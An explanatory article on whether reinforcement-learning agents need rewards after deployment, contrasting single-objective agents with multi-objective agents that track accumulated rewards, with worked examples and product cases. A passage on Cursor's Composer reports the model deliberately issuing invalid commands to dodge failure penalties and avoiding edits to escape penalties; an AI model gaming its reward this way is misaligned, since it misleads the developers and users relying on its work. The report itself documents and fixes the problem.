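# Whether deployed reinforcement-learning agents need continuing rewards, and how multi-objective agents differ

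## What is a reward for, and what changes when training ends?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, from its surroundings or its designers, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. Developers then deploy the trained agent, which means they put it to work on its intended task. Only some agents still need rewards after deployment.

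A conventional reinforcement-learning agent can do without rewards once training ends, but an agent with several objectives may still need them. While a robot learns to fold clothes, its developers may use extra sensors or human judges to score every attempt. Once it folds well enough, they can ship it with only its cameras. A controller that shares water between two farms may need more than that if the owner judges each day by the farm that received less. By the afternoon, the right valve setting depends on how much water each farm has already received, and those amounts are the controller's rewards. Because pressure in the pipes varies, the amounts can't be calculated from the valve settings alone. If someone removes the flow meters, the controller does its job worse, even though it has nothing left to learn. Vamplew and Foale (2026) drew this contrast in *Multi-objective Reinforcement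 Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* and argued that earlier research had overlooked it.

### States, actions and returns

*A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a basic cycle in which, at each step, the agent measures the current state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on that state and action. The policy is the rule that turns the agent's inputs into an action, or into a probability for each action. In a modern robot, the policy is a neural network whose parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts.

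An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as folding one shirt. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many formulations also multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps after the start by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a discount factor usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The reward is −1 at every step before the last. At the last step, it is 0 if the robot succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. Suppose that folding a shirt takes four steps (a real one takes far more). If the robot succeeds, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the return is −3. Finishing in three steps gives a better return of −2, so the scheme favours speed as well as success. If the fold fails and the penalty is 100, the four-step return drops to −103.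 Amin and colleagues use no discounting, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the successful four-step episode would have a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. After two steps of that episode, the robot's accumulated reward without discounting is −2, and the rest of the return is still to come.

### Two routes into an agent

A learning rule can use a reward to change an agent's parameters, which alters how the agent behaves from then on. A policy can also take the reward as an input, like a camera image. The reward then alters the next action without changing any parameters.

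A T-shirt-folding robot illustrates the learning rule. In *ReCal-VLA*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot with a single reward at the end of each episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot made attempts in groups of four from the same starting position. The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the actions of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the robot learns nothing from that group.

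The reward is not an input to the network that picks the actions. Chang and colleagues define their policy as a function of camera images and a written instruction. After 160 training episodes on the real robot, its success rate at folding shirts had risen from 58% to 86%, measured on 50 test episodes in a single training run. The researchers scored those 50 folds only to measure the policy's performance, and it would have folded the shirts the same way without the scores.

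Training rewards often draw on information that the policy does not receive directly. The laundry set-up in *ALOE* (2026) penalises the robot for closing its gripper on nothing, picking up several layers of cloth, shaking a garment repeatedly and starting to fold before the garment is flat. The policy's listed inputs are three cameras and 32 readings from the robot's own body. Some other tasks need special equipment for scoring. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. They call this instrumentation a bottleneck because each new task needs its own. A conventional agent needs this scoring equipment only during training.

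Some writers on AI safety base a general account of reward on the learning rule. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares training to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit on command, which produces a dog that sits without any dog ever getting a biscuit. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* likewise describes reward as shaping a network's habits of thought during training. Both descriptions fit the T-shirt robot well, but they don't cover what happens when the network receives the reward as an input.

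The writer Gwern gave a simple example of that case in an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* An agent repeatedly chooses between a left arm, which gives a reward of 1, and a right arm, which gives 0. A network with no inputs, trained on these rewards, learns to choose the left arm. If the rewards are swapped after training stops, it keeps choosing left for as long as it runs. Gwern compares this with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, trained on rewards that sometimes swap and given its own past rewards as input. After a swap, this network chooses the wrong arm a few times (Gwern suggests five), receives nothing, and moves to the other arm, with no change to its parameters. The example is an illustration without measured results, but the mechanism is familiar from research on agents that learn how to learn. The recurrent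 network uses reward as evidence about the world and could not detect the swap without it.

### After training

After the main training run, an agent can be in one of three situations, and a missing reward has a different effect in each.

The simplest case is a frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change and whose inputs contain no reward, so it has no use for a reward signal. For an agent with one reward and an ordinary return, leaving the reward out of the inputs usually doesn't reduce performance, because the rewards already received are the same whatever the agent does next. Vamplew and Foale add the condition that the environment is static. If it changes, a frozen policy may perform badly, and its developers will need rewards again to retrain it.

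A policy can also keep learning while it works. Amin and colleagues let their robot attempt a task, label each episode as a success or a failure, sometimes have a person take over to correct a mistake, and then retrain the policy on everything collected so far. They can repeat the cycle, though one round often brought a significant improvement. If the labels stopped, the robot would keep folding but would no longer improve. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) states more generally that an agent without reward signals cannot update its parameters and continues to act on its current policy.

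A frozen policy can also have memory, as Gwern's recurrent network does. Its parameters are fixed, but it keeps an internal record that changes during the episode and affects its actions. Memory alone does not create a need for rewards. A robot that remembers where it put the towels, for example, needs a camera to do so. But if the record consists of rewards, the policy has to keep receiving them, and losing them can damage its behaviour within the same episode. The water controller is a policy of this kind, and its memory can be as small as two running totals, one for each farm.

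### Rewards with several parts

The controller's reward at each step is a pair of numbers, the water delivered to the one farm and to the other. The standard model for such problems is the multi-objective Markov decision process. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, define it by six components:

- a set of states *S*;
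- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a discount factor γ;
- a probability distribution μ over starting states;
- a reward function **R**, which returns a vector with one number for each objective.

The multi-objective model differs from the single-objective one only in its reward function, which returns a vector instead of one number. The return is then a vector too, and vectors have no natural order. We can't rank a day that gives the farms 8 and 2 units of water against a day that gives them 4 and 5 until someone says how to weigh one farm against the other. The utility function *u* does this by turning a vector of returns into a single number for how good the outcome is for the user.

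Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) accept that this may be possible in principle, but dispute that it is always practical for designers to combine objectives into a single number from the start. Sometimes nobody knows the right weights at training time, as when one objective is to limit pollution and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Sometimes users cannot put their preferences into a formula and would find it easier to choose among finished policies. Sometimes the formula is known but non-linear, so converting the rewards to a single number at each step and adding them up gives the wrong total.

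A linear utility function is a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the utility is the number of kilos of each multiplied by its price. It makes no difference whether the owner prices each truckload as it leaves or the whole pile at the end:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_t \gamma^t\mathbf{r}_t=\sum_t \gamma^t(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t)$$

Here **w** is the list of weights and **r**ₜ is the reward vector at step *t*. The designers can therefore replace each reward vector with its weighted sum and train a single-objective agent.

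Non-linear utilities do not allow this. Suppose that the utility is the product of the two objectives, which favours balance, and that an episode gives rewards of (3, 0) and then (0, 3). Applying the utility to each step separately and adding the results gives 0 + 0 = 0, but applying it to the return of the whole episode, (3, 3), gives 9. The second reward adds utility only because of the first.

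### Two ways to average

When outcomes involve chance, a non-linear utility raises a further question: should one average first and then apply the utility function, or the other way round? The scalarised expected return (SER) averages the returns over many episodes and then applies the utility function to the average. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode's return and then averages the results. For a policy π,

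$$\text{SER}(\pi)=u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\mathbf{r}_t\,\middle|\,\pi\right]\right)$$

$$\text{ESR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\mathbf{r}_t\right)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over everything that chance may bring.

Roijers and colleagues show with a small example how far apart the two can be. An agent chooses between a fair lottery, which pays (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and a certain payment of (1, 1). The utility is again the product. In the original the payments repeat for ever with discounting. Paid once, they give the same ranking with simpler numbers:

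| Criterion and utility | Lottery | Certain (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SER, product | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| ESR, product | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| SER or ESR, linear with weights of ½ | 1.5 | 1 |

Under SER the lottery ranks higher than the certain payment, because its average outcome is (1.5, 1.5). Under ESR the certain payment ranks higher, because every episode of the lottery leaves one objective with nothing, which gives the lottery a value of zero. With a linear utility the two criteria agree. As *AETDICE* (2026) explains, a linear function commutes with the expectation, so applying the utility before or after averaging gives the same result.

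The right criterion depends on how the user experiences the outcomes. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs each day. It cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay, and a slow job does little harm if the others make up for it, so SER is suitable. A patient who undergoes a treatment once does not benefit from a good average over other patients, so ESR is appropriate. The same task can call for either criterion. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter should plan by SER if a flexible employer lets them offset late days with early ones, but by ESR if they are fined for each late arrival.

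Mertens and colleagues add a third option, applying the utility function to the reward vector at every step and summing the results. This suits harm that occurs at once, such as injury in a car crash. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact, so a series of light bumps does not add up to one violent collision. Because this option produces a single number at each step, the result is an ordinary single-objective agent.

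They also argue that one problem may need all three treatments. Their example is a small company that assigns three employees to tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose on one day can injure a worker immediately, which calls for a utility at each step. Average exposure over many months determines chronic harm, which SER captures. The total dose over a single month also matters, which calls for ESR. In that case, the scheduler would probably have to track how much each employee has already absorbed and adjust assignments for the remaining days.

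## Why can most agents trained on a single reward run without it?

The controller that shares water between two farms needs its running totals because its owner does not judge the day by a plain sum. Most reinforcement-learning agents aim to maximize the expected sum of a single reward. For them, a little algebra shows that past rewards cannot affect which action is best.

### Past rewards cancel out

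At step *t* of an episode, the return splits into a part that the agent has received and a part still to come:

$$G=\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i r_i}_{C,\ \text{already received}}+\gamma^t\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}}_{\text{still to come}}$$

By the time the agent chooses, the accumulated reward *C* is a fixed number. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected value of the part still to come if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

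$$\arg\max_a\left[C+\gamma^t Q(s,a)\right]=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

where "arg max" means the action that gives the highest value. *C* adds the same amount to every action's total, and γ*ᵗ* multiplies every action's future by the same positive factor, so neither can change the ranking.

Suppose one option is worth 5 in future reward and another is worth 3. If the agent has received nothing so far, the totals are 5 and 3. If it has received 100, they are 105 and 103. The better option leads by 2 either way, so an agent that knew its accumulated reward would make the same choice as one that didn't.

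Textbook definitions imply this result. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) defines an optimal policy as one that maximises *Q*, and the sum in its definition of *Q* starts at the current step, so it leaves out past rewards. The paper also describes a corridor with a small coin at one end, a large coin at the other and a button in between. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed the button, which carries a penalty. It has to press the button during training to learn which coin is better. An agent following the optimal policy then walks straight to the large coin without pressing the button, because the coin is worth the same whether or not the agent sees the reward.

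So designers lose nothing by leaving the reward out of the policy's inputs. Many agents also train with a critic, a second network that estimates the value of future rewards. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* that developers often discard the critic too when they deploy the policy.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards;
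- the state contains everything that matters for the future;
- the environment does not change;
- the policy is frozen.

Vamplew and Foale state the conditions about the environment and the frozen policy. The other two conditions are easier to miss. For example, an owner who judges the day by the worse-off farm is not maximising a sum, so the reward accumulated so far matters when choosing the next action.

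The assumption about the state fails when past rewards carry information that the state lacks. In the example of the two arms that sometimes swap their rewards, the past reward still cancels when the agent compares its options, but it is also a clue to which arm now gives which reward. The options' future values, the 5 and the 3, then depend on what the agent received before. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, judge that almost every real system where one would want to use reinforcement learning has something the agent cannot observe, such as wear in a motor, build-up in a pipe or the mood of a user. Designers often respond by giving the policy a memory of earlier observations. That memory has to include rewards only if they reveal something that the other observations do not.

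### When the environment changes

Hidden wear, such as a pump losing efficiency over the years, also makes an environment drift. Retraining the policy requires rewards, but the equipment or people that supplied them may no longer be available.

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, looked for a way to adapt without rewards. They divided the policy network into a feature extractor, which processes camera images, and a part that turns the features into actions. During training, the feature extractor was also used for a side task, predicting which action the agent took between one image and the next. The agent can always check this prediction because it knows what it did. After deployment, the researchers switched off the reward but continued the side task, updating the feature extractor slightly with each new image and keeping the part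 that picks actions fixed.

This improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments. In one test, a real robot arm trained in simulation had to push a cube to a red disc. Compared with keeping the network frozen, adaptation raised the success rate from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth that added friction, and from 72% to 84% under moving disco lights. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so adaptation produced six more successes on the tablecloth and three more under the lights.

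How well the method works depends heavily on the side task. In a maze game, the researchers changed the walls, floor, ceiling or lighting. Adapting by predicting actions lowered the agent's average return in all four versions, in one case from 239 to −460, while adapting by working out how far an image had been rotated raised it in all four. The researchers could tell the difference because they computed rewards for their evaluation, but an agent adapting without those rewards would have had no sign that it was getting worse.

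Alfarra and colleagues instead keep the critic, which developers usually discard after training, and freeze it. The robot receives no new rewards, but the rewards used in training still guide it through the critic. Every 128 steps, the robot adjusts its policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly. It does this using a store of recent observations, weighted towards situations that the critic rates poorly. Because the critic can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, the method also favours actions for which the critic's predictions are more spread out. In one test, the team fixed weights to two legs of a four-legged robot and let it adapt for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150, with some improvement on each of the five commands tested.

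Other recent systems vary in what they update and how much feedback they need. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) keeps every network weight fixed and adjusts only a compact internal estimate of the physics, by comparing the predicted and actual results of actions. The agent in *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) follows written directions and adapts without rewards, success labels or human comments. The robot model in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward, but this is an estimate of progress that needs no outside supervision. By contrast, *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) adapts an agent to unfamiliar apps using practice tasks that come with a task reward.

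Adaptation without fresh rewards works best when the goal stays the same and only the environment's appearance or physics changes. Hansen and colleagues suspect that their method stays stable over long runs because the agent is not learning a new task. A robot that adapts by predicting its own movements will not discover that a household now wants its shirts folded differently.

### Rewards for the operator

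The people who run a system may want rewards even when the policy doesn't need them to act, because they need to notice if it is acting badly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each safety constraint separately, both during training and once the policy is running. They also advise breaking the overall reward into its components, such as speed and energy use, and looking at the worst-served users as well as the average, which could look good even if one group of users fared badly.

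Monitoring doesn't require rewards to be as prompt or complete as learning from them or acting on them does. Scores that arrive a week late, or cover only a sample of episodes, can still reveal a decline in performance. If the measuring equipment breaks, the operator can no longer track the policy's performance, but the policy's next action doesn't change.

Something important can also happen without the agent receiving a reward. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The floor is wet, but nobody is there to give the negative reward. They propose a formal model in which the environment always generates a reward and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. When the agent can't see it, the monitor returns a special symbol, ⊥, instead of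 a number.

### A missing reward is not a reward of zero

The special symbol matters because software often fills a gap with a zero, and an agent that is still learning treats that zero as a fact about the world. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows the effect clearly. It keeps an estimate of *Q* for each action in each state and, after every step, moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

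$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here α is the step size, *r* is the reward and *s′* is the state that follows.

Suppose the action "stay" leads back to the same state and gives a reward of 1 each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of staying for ever is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a well-trained learner will have that estimate. If the reward sensor then fails and outputs only zeros, the first zero changes the estimate to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.9, with a step size of 0.1. Each further zero multiplies the estimate by 0.99, so it falls to about 3.7 after 100 steps and approaches 0.

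The error soon affects behaviour. Suppose the learner could also leave, and estimates that leaving is worth 5. After 69 zeros, its estimate for staying drops below 5 and it leaves, although staying is as good as before. If the software had skipped the update whenever a reward was missing, the estimate would have remained at 10 and the learner would have stayed. A frozen policy that doesn't take reward as an input would also have stayed, whether the sensor sent zeros, random numbers or nothing.

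Zero is not a neutral value either, because its meaning depends on the other rewards in the scheme. In the previous section's laundry example, each step gives a reward of −1, so a learner would receive more reward from a run of false zeros than from any normal progress.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes an experiment in which skipping updates causes problems of its own. A simulated robot waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only if it asks for monitoring, which adds a reward of −0.2 each time. Under the ideal policy, the robot waters well and never asks for monitoring.

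The researchers compared three ways of handling the unseen rewards. A learner that replaced them with zeros ended up always asking for monitoring, at least partly because watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0 when unmonitored and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when monitored. A learner that skipped the unseen steps asked for monitoring whenever it watered, since it had learned only from monitored steps. The learner that filled the gaps with predictions from a reward model soon stopped asking and performed best.

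Designers of commercial systems have had to make the same choice. Personalizer, a Microsoft service that learns which content to show each user, waits a set time for an application to report a reward. If none arrives, it assigns a default, which is zero in most scenarios according to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*. That is reasonable if silence means that the user ignored the item. But if the reporting code has broken, the model is trained as if users had ignored everything it showed. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources in 2023 and plans to retire the service in October 2026.

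### Language models

A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its input and the next word or piece of a word as its action. Developers commonly train it with one of two kinds of reward. In training from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its scores determine how the language model's weights change. In training with checkable rewards, a program tests whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works.

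A company normally serves the finished model to users without either kind of score. It may store a click on a thumbs-down button for later training, but the model's weights stay as they are. If the user types "that's wrong", the next answer may well change, because the complaint is now part of the model's input.

User feedback therefore usually takes effect between releases. GitHub reports that it trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's editing suggestions, some to address specific complaints from developers. Each candidate has to pass offline tests, a trial by GitHub's staff and a live comparison before it replaces the current model.

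The makers of the code editor Cursor shortened this cycle to hours. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025, contrast their method with that of most other providers, who release a new model every few months. They illustrate their reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

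$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it is less sure than that. The zero here is a real reward, and it does useful work as the dividing line between good suggestions and bad ones.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

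By March 2026 the company was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, which the company can repeat several times a day. The company collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The gains in a live comparison were modest. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

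Composer also had the missing-reward problem. The team at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so those attempts earned no reward. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue invalid commands on purpose to avoid the negative reward for failing. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team saw in monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

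Even in these products, each released version has fixed weights between updates, so it would keep suggesting code if the feedback stopped.

### The case for learning without end

Some researchers think it is a mistake to train an agent and then freeze it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual and only recent habits in AI make it seem otherwise.

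Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn from rewards that measure consequences. Human judges usually rate an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, so an agent trained on their ratings can't discover strategies that the judges underrate. A health assistant's reward might instead use its owner's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor's might use exam results. These signals take weeks or months to arrive, so the agent has to keep learning while people use it. Silver and Sutton also argue that a fixed system grows less suited to a changing world. An agent that kept learning could work around a broken part, adjust to a pandemic, or detect that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. Its designers could correct a badly chosen reward before the agent had pursued it too far.

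The essay proposes a research programme but reports few results from deployed systems, and not all of its examples require rewards. Alfarra and colleagues' robot adjusted to its weighted legs without rewards. The example of upset users is stronger, because an agent needs some form of feedback to learn what people have come to want. Cursor's figures also support the argument, but they come from an unusually favourable setting where millions of users judge suggestions within seconds as part of their normal work. A hospital or a water company would wait far longer for feedback, and a bad experiment there would do more harm.

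Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to step in. An agent that keeps learning can also acquire new faults after its release, as Composer did with its broken commands. Freezing a model preserves its existing faults, but it ensures that users get the same weights the developers tested.

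## Why do past rewards matter once the utility is non-linear?

An agent that maximises a plain sum of rewards can ignore the reward it has already accumulated, *C*, when it compares actions. If it has a utility function *u*, it has to rank its actions by the expected value of *u*(*C* + future rewards), and *C* can change that ranking unless *u* is linear.

### Where the sum breaks

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, express this as an inequality. They write **R**⁻ for the discounted rewards from before the current step and **R**⁺ for those from that step onwards:

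$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^-+\mathbf{R}^+)\right]\;\neq\;u(\mathbf{R}^-)+\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^+)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the best expected utility the user can still get from the episode. An agent that chose its actions without considering past rewards would maximise the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when the utility is a weighted sum, but they can differ for other utilities, and the plan that maximises the right-hand side can then give the user a poor expected utility.

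Their example is a cook who has until 5 p.m. to gather fish from a river and wood from a forest. At each step the cook can gather or walk to the other place. An attempt at the river catches a fish with probability 0.1, and an attempt in the woods yields a piece of wood with probability 0.9. Grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is

$$u=\min\left(\text{fish},\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{\text{wood}}{2}\right\rfloor\right)$$

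where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose five steps remain and the cook is at the river with no wood. A cook who already has two fish should leave at once, which allows four attempts at collecting wood and gives an expected 1.65 grilled fish. Fishing for one more step would leave only three attempts, which can yield enough wood for at most one fish, and the expected number would fall to 0.97.

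A cook with no fish should stay and fish. Fishing for up to two steps, and leaving as soon as they catch one, gives a 17% chance of a meal. Leaving at once gives at most an 8% chance, because the cook would have to find two pieces of wood, walk back and catch a fish on the last step. Roijers and colleagues describe both cases but don't give these figures, which follow from the probabilities in their example. The cook is in the same place at the same time in both cases, and only the catch differs.

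The effect doesn't depend on a utility with a sharp minimum. In the toxic-exposure problem of Mertens and colleagues, where a scheduler assigns three employees to hazardous tasks, each employee's monthly utility follows a smooth curve:

$$u(D)=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.02(D-400)}}$$

Here *D* is the employee's total dose for the month. The least experienced employee absorbs about 56 units in a day on the most toxic task. Such a day lowers the utility by about 0.005 if that employee has already absorbed 100 units, but by 0.27, from 0.60 to 0.33, if they have already absorbed 380. A scheduler that applied a fixed penalty to each day's dose would treat the two days alike.

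### The augmented state

Designers can deal with this by making the past part of the state. Vamplew and Foale define the augmented state as the observed state together with the accumulated reward, which now has one total for each objective:

$$\mathbf{r}^{acc}_t=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\mathbf{r}_i \qquad\qquad s^A_t=\left(s_t,\ \mathbf{r}^{acc}_t\right)$$

For the cook, the augmented state is the current place plus two numbers, the fish and the wood gathered so far.

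They credit the term to Peter Geibel. In his 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, Geibel considered a robot that has to collect as many items as possible without running out of energy. He wrote that including the battery level in the state was already "RL folklore". His augmented state space applies the same idea to any accumulated cost, whether or not a sensor measures it.

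With discounting, the agent can't update its total correctly unless it also knows how much time has passed. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the total on the first step but only 5.9 on the sixth.

The larger state can make learning harder. Geibel divided the accumulated cost into *N* intervals and allowed episodes of up to *T* steps, which turns a problem with |*X*| states into one with |*X*|*NT*. A task with 30 states, 20 intervals and 50 steps then has 30,000 states. In his tests on small random problems, the method that used the larger state performed worst of the four, and none of the learning strategies he tried improved its results. He attributed this to the number of states and the rounding of costs into intervals. Methods that ignored the accumulated cost, such as one that maximised a weighted sum of reward and cost, did better.

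An augmented state makes better policies possible, but the agent still has to learn them. Geibel's learner treated each interval as a separate state. Later designers usually feed the totals into a neural network, which can apply what it learns at one total to similar totals.

In return for the extra size, the problem becomes an ordinary single-reward problem again. *AETDICE* shows how, for a task without discounting. At each step, the agent receives the change in utility that its latest reward vector has caused:

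$$\tilde r_t=u\left(\mathbf{r}^{acc}_t+\mathbf{r}_t\right)-u\left(\mathbf{r}^{acc}_t\right)$$

On the first step it receives *u*(**r**₀). Adding these amounts cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the whole episode.

With the product utility, if an agent receives rewards of (3, 0) and then (0, 3), the first step adds 0 utility and the second adds 9, which is the utility of the final total, (3, 3). If the first reward had been (1, 0), the second would have added only 3. The agent therefore can't tell what (0, 3) is worth without knowing the total so far. For a weighted sum, the formula reduces to *u*(**r**ₜ), so the agent doesn't need to track the total.

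### One state, two right answers

Vamplew and Foale's first example reduces the problem to two steps. The agent begins in a state where every action leads to the same second state and gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. In the second state, one action (here called "left") gives (4, 0), the other ("right") gives (0, 4), and either ends the episode. The utility is the smaller of the two reward totals, and the criterion is ESR, which averages the utility of individual episodes.

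| First reward | Total and utility after left | Total and utility after right |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (8, 0), utility 0 | (4, 4), utility 4 |
| (0, 4) | (4, 4), utility 4 | (0, 8), utility 0 |

An agent that knows its first reward picks the action that pays the other objective and gets a utility of 4 in every episode. A policy that receives only the state can't do this. Suppose it picks left with probability *p*. Its chance of ending with (4, 4) is

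$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12 p=\tfrac12$$

whatever *p* is. It therefore averages 2, half of what is possible, and choosing at random is no better than always going left.

To improve on this policy, the agent has to receive the first reward. More training wouldn't help, and neither would a memory of earlier states and actions, because every episode passes through the same two states regardless of what that reward was.

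The best action can also change after a much smaller past reward. In an example from *AETDICE*, an agent chooses between final rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and aims for the highest product of its two reward totals. If it has no past rewards, the products are 9, 16 and 9, so it should choose (4, 4). If it has already received (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so it should choose (1, 9) instead.

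### Planning with the totals included

Much of reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the expected value of the state that follows. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) explains why this fails for a non-linear utility. Suppose that the utility is the product of the total rewards for two objectives, and that an agent can choose a future worth (1, 1) or one worth (10, 0). Taken alone, the first future is better, with a utility of 1 rather than 0. But if the agent has already received (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second future is better, with a utility of 100 rather than 11.

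Their extended equation adds two arguments to the value function, the accumulated reward **R** and the number of steps left, *t*. In an episode of *T* steps,

$$V^*(s,\mathbf{R},0)=u(\mathbf{R})$$

$$V^*(s,\mathbf{R},t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;V^*\left(s',\ \mathbf{R}+\gamma^{T-t}\mathbf{r}(s,a),\ t-1\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. In the ordinary equation, the reward is added to the value of the next state. Here it goes into the running total instead, and the utility function comes in only when no steps remain.

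Peng and colleagues use a robot taxi to show what such preferences look like. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A and has three steps before it must recharge. A ride in A pays (1, 0), a ride in B pays (0, 1), and driving between them takes a step and pays nothing. The best totals it can reach are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). With weights of *w* and 1 − *w*, these are worth 3*w*, 1 and 2(1 − *w*). The balanced outcome would win only if *w* were below ⅓ and above ½ at once, so no weighted sum ever selects it. The product does, and the extended equation finds the route by working backwards:

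1. With one step left in B and a total of (1, 0), a ride brings the total to (1, 1). This situation is worth 1.
2. With two steps left in A and a total of (1, 0), another ride would leave too little time to serve B, so its value is 0. Driving to B leads to the situation worth 1, so the taxi should drive.
3. With three steps left in A and nothing accumulated, a ride leads to the situation in step 2. Driving to B straight away would leave too little time to return and serve A. The taxi should take the ride.

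In neighbourhood A, then, the right action is a ride at first and a drive later.

The equation also means that the agent can discard the individual rewards and keep one running total for each objective. Two histories have the same value if they end in the same state, with the same total for each objective and the same time left. Peng and colleagues prove that this holds in general for their setting.

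Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), turns the equation into a table. Because discounted totals can take infinitely many values, it rounds each total down to a multiple of a chosen precision, α. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For every state and every rounded total, it records the utility of that total as the value with no steps left.
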